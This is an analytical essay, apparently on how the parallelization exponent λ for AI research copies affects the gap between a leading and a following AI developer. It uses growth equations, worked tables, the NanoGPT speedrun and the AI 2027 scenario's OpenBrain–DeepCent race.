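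Parallel work may still cause part of the loss, for instance if several agents write overlapping code or a researcher has too many agents to supervise. Lines of code per person don't show how much of the loss comes from parallel work.

*The Novelty Bottleneck* offers a theory of how supervision might limit such teams. It assumes that people must specify, check and correct a fixed share of the work, and that faster agents create more for them to coordinate. In this model, the best number of people on a team falls as agents improve. A task four times as large needs four times the human effort, but a larger team can finish it in only twice the time. The paper's simulations follow from these assumptions and do not measure real teams. The theory also has little bearing on copies that work without human supervision.

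### Experiments that could measure λ

Trammell suggests the NanoGPT speedrun as a test problem for his proposed experiment. In this public contest, people compete to train a small language model to a set standard as fast as possible on eight H100 chips (METR, 2026). By April 2026, AI agents had set four of the recent records.

In a related contest to reduce the number of training steps, Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) reports that two AI agents ran about 10,000 experiments in two weeks, using 14,000 hours of H200 time. The best result was 2,930 steps, 2% below the human record of 2,990. Since the number of agents did not change, this result can't be used to estimate λ. METR (2026) estimates that each further 1% improvement in the NanoGPT speedrun costs very roughly $2,500 in human labor. METR wants to compare such costs for people and AI agents, and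 find the budget above which people become cheaper. That would measure the returns to spending, but it would not show how much of any decline in returns is due to working in parallel and how much is due to improvements getting harder to find.

Trammell's experiment would separate the effects of duplicated work and poor coordination from those of increasing difficulty. Suppose 10 copies make training 2% faster in a week, 100 copies make it 6% faster, and 1,000 copies make it 7% faster. The exponent would be about 0.48 for the first tenfold increase and 0.07 for the second. With such small improvements, increasing difficulty would explain little of the drop, so the likely cause would be duplicated work or poor coordination. Trammell also wants to know how improved coordination tools would shift the point at which extra agents stop helping. Repeating the experiment with successive generations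 of AI and tools would give a first estimate of how fast this parallelization ceiling rises.

If every team gets the same number of chips, larger teams may do badly because they run short of compute for experiments. If the number of chips grows with the number of copies, as in most of the 2026 experiments, the result combines the returns to labor and compute. Running both versions would show how much of the loss comes from the compute shortage. A third version could replace some copies with different models to measure how much the lack of diversity hurts performance.

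Other researchers have called for experiments on related questions. One would give researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and measure how much their progress changes, to show how far compute limits research. Another would test whether improvements found in small training runs also work in large ones. If they do, copies could learn more from small experiments, and a compute shortage would matter less. A third would measure how much software progress comes from better data. None of these would measure λ directly, but the compute experiment would help separate λ from other limits on research. Tests at the largest scale would be expensive, since they require a training run as big as those of the leading AI companies.

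## How does the exponent change the gap between a leader and a follower?

A low parallelization exponent reduces what a leader gains from having more chips. If two developers differ only in how much compute they have, the leader gets R^λ times as much research out of its copies, where R is the compute ratio:

| Compute ratio (R) | λ = 0.3 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.7 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 2 |
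| 5 | 1.6 | 2.2 | 3.1 | 5 |
| 10 | 2 | 3.2 | 5 | 10 |

The leader's advantage depends on the ratio of its research compute to the follower's, which may differ from the ratio of their total compute. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), a model of how fast AI labs advance, any compute that a lab moves into research must come from serving customers or from safety work. A leader with twice as many chips as the follower has no advantage if it uses half as large a share of them for research.

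### The leader and follower in AI 2027

In *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a fictional American company called OpenBrain races a Chinese project called DeepCent. DeepCent steals OpenBrain's best model in February 2027, so for a short time both have the same model, but OpenBrain has twice as much compute. With λ at 0.5, OpenBrain's research would be 1.41 times as fast as DeepCent's. With the exponent of 0.32 that Kokotajlo and Lifland's takeoff forecast implies, it would be 1.25 times as fast.

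AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projects that by the end of the year, the leading company, OpenBrain, will use 20% of the world's AI compute and China's advanced AI projects will use 12%. The compute ratio is then 1.67, and OpenBrain's advantage falls to 1.29 times if λ is 0.5 and 1.18 times if λ is 0.32.

The scenario describes a much bigger difference. In August, when OpenBrain has 20% of world compute and China 10%, DeepCent moves at half OpenBrain's pace, "mainly due to the compute deficit". The follower also has a progress multiplier of 10 in the scenario, compared with 25 for the leader. If the number of copies were the only difference, λ would have to be 1 for the leader to be twice as fast, and 1.3 for it to be 2.5 times as fast.

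OpenBrain has a better model by August, which explains some of this. Each multiplier also compares a developer with its own pace without AI, so the ratio of the multipliers may not equal the ratio of the developers' speeds. The rest probably comes from experiment compute, which R^λ leaves out.

One of the American government's contingency plans in the scenario is to give other American companies' data centers to OpenBrain, which would raise OpenBrain's share of world compute from 20% to 50%. Counting only the additional copies, this would speed up OpenBrain's research by 32% if the exponent λ is 0.3, 58% if it is 0.5, and 90% if it is 0.7.

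### How much later the follower arrives

So far, the leader's advantage has come only from its chips. But a leader that improves its software faster can also run more copies on each chip, which speeds up its research further. When AI does all the research, Jones's equation becomes:

**(dA/dt) / A = k × C^λ × A^(λ−β)**

Here C is a developer's compute, A is the level of its software, and k is a constant. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* uses the same equation to study a single developer. The comparisons between two developers below are calculations from the equation, not results from that paper.

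Suppose both developers start with the same software and their compute stays fixed. The time needed to get from level A₀ to level A₁ is:

**T = 1 / (k × C^λ) × ∫ A^(β−λ−1) dA**

The integral runs from A₀ to A₁ for both developers, so its value is the same and only C^λ differs. The follower therefore takes R^λ times as long as the leader to reach any given level.

This rule doesn't depend on β, except through the leader's own time. It holds whether progress accelerates or slows down. It even holds if the returns to research change along the way, as long as both developers face the same returns at the same level of software.

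The next table shows how long the follower takes to reach a level that the leader reaches in 12 months, when the leader has twice the compute:

| | λ = 0.3 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.7 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both developers' compute stays fixed | 14.8 months | 17.0 months | 19.5 months | 24 months |
| Both developers' compute doubles every six months | 14.2 months | 15.3 months | 16.1 months | 16.8 months |

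The second row uses the growth rate from *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), a model of whether rival countries could sustain a pause in AI development. That rate is close to the one in the *Compute Forecast*, where the leading company's compute grows 3.4-fold a year. At this rate, the follower takes six months to reach the amount of compute the leader started with. From then on it can at least repeat the leader's path, so it is never more than six months behind, whatever λ is. The exact value of λ therefore matters less to a forecaster who expects compute to keep growing this fast.

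*The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) derives a corresponding rule for a single developer. In the paper's equation, software becomes infinitely good in a finite time if r is above 1. That time is inversely proportional to the λth power of the research labor that a given level of software provides. Halving the compute halves that labor, so the wait becomes 2^λ times as long.

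They also calculate how much longer the wait becomes if a developer permanently diverts a fifth of its copies to other work, such as safety research. It is 7% longer if λ is 0.3 and 25% longer if λ is 1. A leader that assigns part of its workforce to safety therefore loses less time when λ is low.

Li and colleagues illustrate their results with a λ of 1.40, taken from a September 2026 working paper by Chan and colleagues. This value is far above those in the other takeoff models. If it were right, a follower with half the leader's compute would take 2.6 times as long.

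Luck can also change the order of arrival. In one simulation, improvements arrive at random times, and each makes the software about 1.5 times as good, on geometric average. If one developer is 1.41 times as fast as the other and their luck is independent, the slower one arrives first about 26% of the time. If progress consists of many 1% improvements instead, luck hardly matters.

### How far behind the follower's software is

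Even a short delay can leave the follower with much worse software, because the leader's may improve enormously in a few months. The size of this capability gap depends mostly on r, the ratio of λ to β.

If r is below 1, each developer's progress slows down. Solving the equation shows that A^(β−λ) then grows by a constant amount each month, and that this amount is proportional to C^λ. After a long time, the starting level no longer matters and the ratio of the two software levels approaches:

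**leader's software / follower's software = R^(λ/(β−λ)) = R^(r/(1−r))**

With twice the compute, the leader's software ends up 2 times as good as the follower's if r is 0.5, 16 times as good if r is 0.8, and 512 times as good if r is 0.9. λ has no separate effect on this limit, but it affects how quickly the gap approaches it.

If r is 1, both developers' software grows exponentially, but the leader's grows faster, so the gap grows without limit. If r is above 1, the gap becomes infinite at a finite date in the equation, because the leader's software becomes infinitely good while the follower's is still finite.

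The next table shows the gap when the leader has improved its software a million-fold, which takes it 12 months. The leader again has twice the follower's compute, and both amounts are fixed.

| | λ = 0.3 | λ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Delay before the follower reaches the same level | 2.8 months | 6.2 months |
| Leader's software advantage at month 12 if r = 0.8 | 5.6 times | 11 times |
| Leader's software advantage at month 12 if r = 1.2 | 31 times | 1,100 times |
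| Leader's software advantage at month 12 if r = 3 | 810 times | 72,000 times |

For a given r, a lower λ reduces both the follower's delay and the software gap. But a low λ can come with an even lower β, which makes r high. With λ at 0.3 and r at 3, the follower is only 2.8 months late, but its software is 810 times worse when the leader finishes. With λ at 0.6 and r at 0.8, the delay is more than twice as long, but the follower's software is only 11 times worse.

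With λ at 0.3, the follower's software at month 12 is as good as the leader's was about 2.3 months earlier. If r is 3, the leader makes almost half of its progress, measured in doublings, in those 2.3 months.

The *Compute Forecast* has a similar pattern. The leading company's progress multiplier averages 10 in the second quarter of 2027, 50 in the third and 2,000 in the fourth. A developer that stayed one quarter behind would have a fifth of the leader's multiplier in the third quarter and a fortieth in the fourth.

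*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* warns that AI systems improving themselves would widen the gap between a leader and a rival a few months behind, making a winner-take-all outcome more likely. Whitfill and Wu quote Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, arguing similarly that a temporary lead could become a lasting one. The equation supports this most clearly if r is above 1. In Tadepalli's simulations, the conditions for sustained acceleration hold only about half the time.

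The largest gaps may not last. If software has a maximum level, the leader reaches it first, and the follower takes R^λ times as long to get there. After that, the leader's remaining advantage is its chips.

A large gap in A may also mean a smaller gap in what the models can do. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) examines whether cheaper open models will catch up with expensive proprietary ones. It discusses an earlier argument by the same authors that the performance gap between models with exponentially growing compute budgets and models with constant budgets could shrink, depending on how compute translates into performance. Both kinds of model benefit from better chips and algorithms in this comparison. If a test has a maximum score, for instance, two developers can get almost the same result despite an enormous difference in efficiency.

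### A leader with a head start

The delay rule assumes that both developers start with the same software. If the leader is already ahead, the follower first has to cover the ground between their starting levels, and its smaller compute slows it down there too:

**follower's time = R^λ × (leader's remaining time + head start)**

The head start is the number of months the leader would need, with its present compute, to get from the follower's level to its own.

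When λ is low, a head start can matter more than extra compute. Suppose the leader needs another 12 months, has a three-month head start, and has twice the follower's compute. If λ is 0.5, the follower needs 21.2 months and arrives 9.2 months after the leader, compared with 5 months if there were no head start. If λ is 0.3, the follower arrives 6.5 months after the leader, with 3.7 months of that delay due to the head start and 2.8 due to the leader's extra compute.

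A follower with more compute than the leader may still not catch up in time. In this example, a follower with twice the compute needs 10.6 months if λ is 0.5, and wins, but needs 12.2 months if λ is 0.3, and narrowly loses. The two tie when λ is 0.32, almost exactly the value implied by AI 2027's takeoff forecast.

However, a follower can also copy what the leader has discovered. In Gan's main example, the follower starts six months behind and gets 81% of its initial progress from ideas that spread from the leader. Each month, this spread closes about a tenth of the capability gap. If the leader stops, the follower takes 12 months to catch up instead of six, because it has less and less to copy as it gets closer. Gan derived the 81% from the lag and catch-up time that the model assumes, rather than measuring it.

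A follower can keep the gap from growing by copying the leader. In Gan's simplified version, where the leader and the follower's own research both move at constant speeds, the gap settles at the size where copying offsets the leader's extra speed. If the leader has twice the follower's compute, that gap is worth about 1.8 months of the leader's progress when λ is 0.3, 2.8 months when λ is 0.5, and 4.7 months when λ is 1. These figures assume that copying stays equally easy. In AI 2027 it gets harder in August, when American security measures catch China's last spy at OpenBrain.

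Gan also considers followers that can't copy anything. One of them does research at 0.71 times the leader's speed when both have the same software. This is the speed that half the leader's compute would give, because Gan's model raises research compute to the power 0.5. If this follower is six months behind when the leader stops, it needs six months to catch up. A follower that is also six months behind but has as much compute as the leader needs only 4.4 months, because both developers' compute has grown since the leader was at the follower's level.

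The lower the exponent, the less a country preserves its lead by restricting a rival's chips compared with protecting its own ideas. In Gan's model, halving the rate at which ideas spread lengthens the follower's catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9, and slowing the follower's own research by 25% lengthens it to 13.5. Slowing research by that much requires taking away 44% of the follower's research compute if the exponent is 0.5, and 62% if it is 0.3.

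### When the leader also has more experiment compute

R^λ counts only the leader's extra copies, but the leader can also run more experiments. Suppose labor and experiment compute have equal weight, and λ applies only to labor. The leader's advantage is then:

**research speed ratio = (R^λ)^0.5 × R^0.5**

If the leader has twice the follower's compute and λ is 0.5, the leader is 1.68 times as fast as the follower, compared with 1.41 times when only copies count. The follower needs 20.2 months to reach what the leader reaches in 12, compared with 17.0 months when only copies count.

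Running many experiments at once may also involve losses. The AI Futures Model raises experiment compute to the power 0.65, and the last row of the next table adds that penalty:

| Research speed ratio when the leader has twice the compute | λ = 0.3 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.7 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies only | 1.23 | 1.41 | 1.62 | 2 |
| Copies and experiments, penalty on labor only | 1.57 | 1.68 | 1.80 | 2 |
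| Copies and experiments, penalty on both | 1.39 | 1.49 | 1.60 | 1.77 |

λ matters less once experiments count. Raising it from 0.3 to 0.7 increases the leader's advantage by 32% if only copies count, but by 15% if experiments count too. If labor can't replace experiments at all and experiments are the bottleneck, twice the compute makes research twice as fast whatever λ is, unless running more experiments has its own penalty.

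Experiment compute explains much of the difference between R^λ and the numbers in AI 2027. Kokotajlo and Lifland's estimates imply an exponent of 0.32 on copies and about 0.40 on experiment compute. Doubling both multiplies research speed by 2^0.72, or 1.65. If OpenBrain is twice as fast as DeepCent in August, its better model accounts for only the remaining factor of 1.2. This fits the scenario's statement that the compute deficit is the main cause of the gap.

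The compute ratio in August may also be larger than 2. According to a footnote in the scenario, DeepCent uses about 75% of China's AI compute, or 7.5% of the world's. OpenBrain's 20% would then be 2.7 times as much, and with an exponent of 0.72, its research would be twice as fast as DeepCent's even without a better model.

The lags in the scenario suggest a similar exponent. Kokotajlo and colleagues put DeepCent two months behind OpenBrain in August and three months behind in November. If the two companies started level in February and compute stayed fixed, both lags imply that OpenBrain was 1.5 times as fast, which gives an exponent of 0.58 on all research compute. If compute instead grew 3.4-fold a year for both companies, the exponent would be between 0.69 and 0.77.

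The agreement with 0.72 may be partly a coincidence. The scenario gives lags in whole months, and DeepCent still has a spy at OpenBrain for most of the period. DeepCent also needs about a month to run the stolen model efficiently on its mix of older and weaker chips. But the scenario seems to assume a larger return to compute than the exponent of 0.32 on copies would suggest.

### When both developers have more copies than they can use

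A parallelization ceiling, the largest number of copies that the tools available at the time can use, can remove the leader's advantage in labor entirely. Suppose the leader runs 300,000 copies and the follower 150,000, and λ is 0.5 up to the ceiling. If the ceiling is above 300,000, the leader gets 1.41 times as much from its research labor as the follower does. If the ceiling is 200,000, the leader gets 1.15 times as much. If it is 100,000, both get the same amount.

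When both developers are at the ceiling and use the same tools, their speed of progress depends on the quality of their software and no longer on how many chips they have. The follower then repeats the leader's path a fixed number of months later, instead of falling further behind in time. If progress still accelerates, the capability gap can keep widening because the leader makes more and more progress in that number of months.

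The leader can still use its extra chips for experiments or faster copies. If experiments have half the weight in research, doubling experiment compute makes the leader's research 1.41 times as fast, even when its labor gives it no advantage.

The leader's advantage shrinks further if some of its time goes to waiting that extra chips can't shorten. Suppose six of the leader's 12 months go to training runs that take just as long for the follower, so only the other six months depend on R^λ. If the leader has twice the follower's compute and λ is 0.5, the follower needs 14.5 months instead of 17.0. Li and colleagues study a model in which each improvement takes a fixed time to deploy before it helps with further research. If r is above 1, software in this model still improves faster and faster, but the long-run pace of this acceleration depends on r and the length of the delay, not on the amount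 of compute.

### When the leader coordinates its copies better

Both developers have had the same λ so far, but one may have a higher λ because it has better tools for dividing work and sharing results. The gap then depends on the size of the workforces as well as the compute ratio. Suppose 1,000 copies would produce research at the same rate at either developer. A leader with 200,000 copies and a λ of 0.6 does research 24 times as fast as those 1,000 copies, and a follower with 100,000 copies and a λ of 0.5 does it 10 times as fast. The leader is therefore 2.4 times as fast as the follower. If both had a λ of 0.5, the leader's extra copies would make it only 1.41 times as fast.

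In this example, better coordination helps more than doubling the compute. The follower would need about 577,000 copies to match the leader's 200,000. If the follower had the better coordination tools instead, it would be slightly faster than the leader despite having half as many copies.

Better tools could also raise the number of copies a developer can use. If both developers have more copies than they can use, a leader whose tools let it use twice as many as the follower gets 2^λ times as much from its labor. The follower can't make up for this by running more copies.

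But an advantage in coordination may be easier to lose than an advantage in chips. In AI 2027, OpenBrain trains its models on research problems that each copy has to solve together with a thousand others. Some of the ability to coordinate is then part of the model, so a rival that steals the model gets that too.
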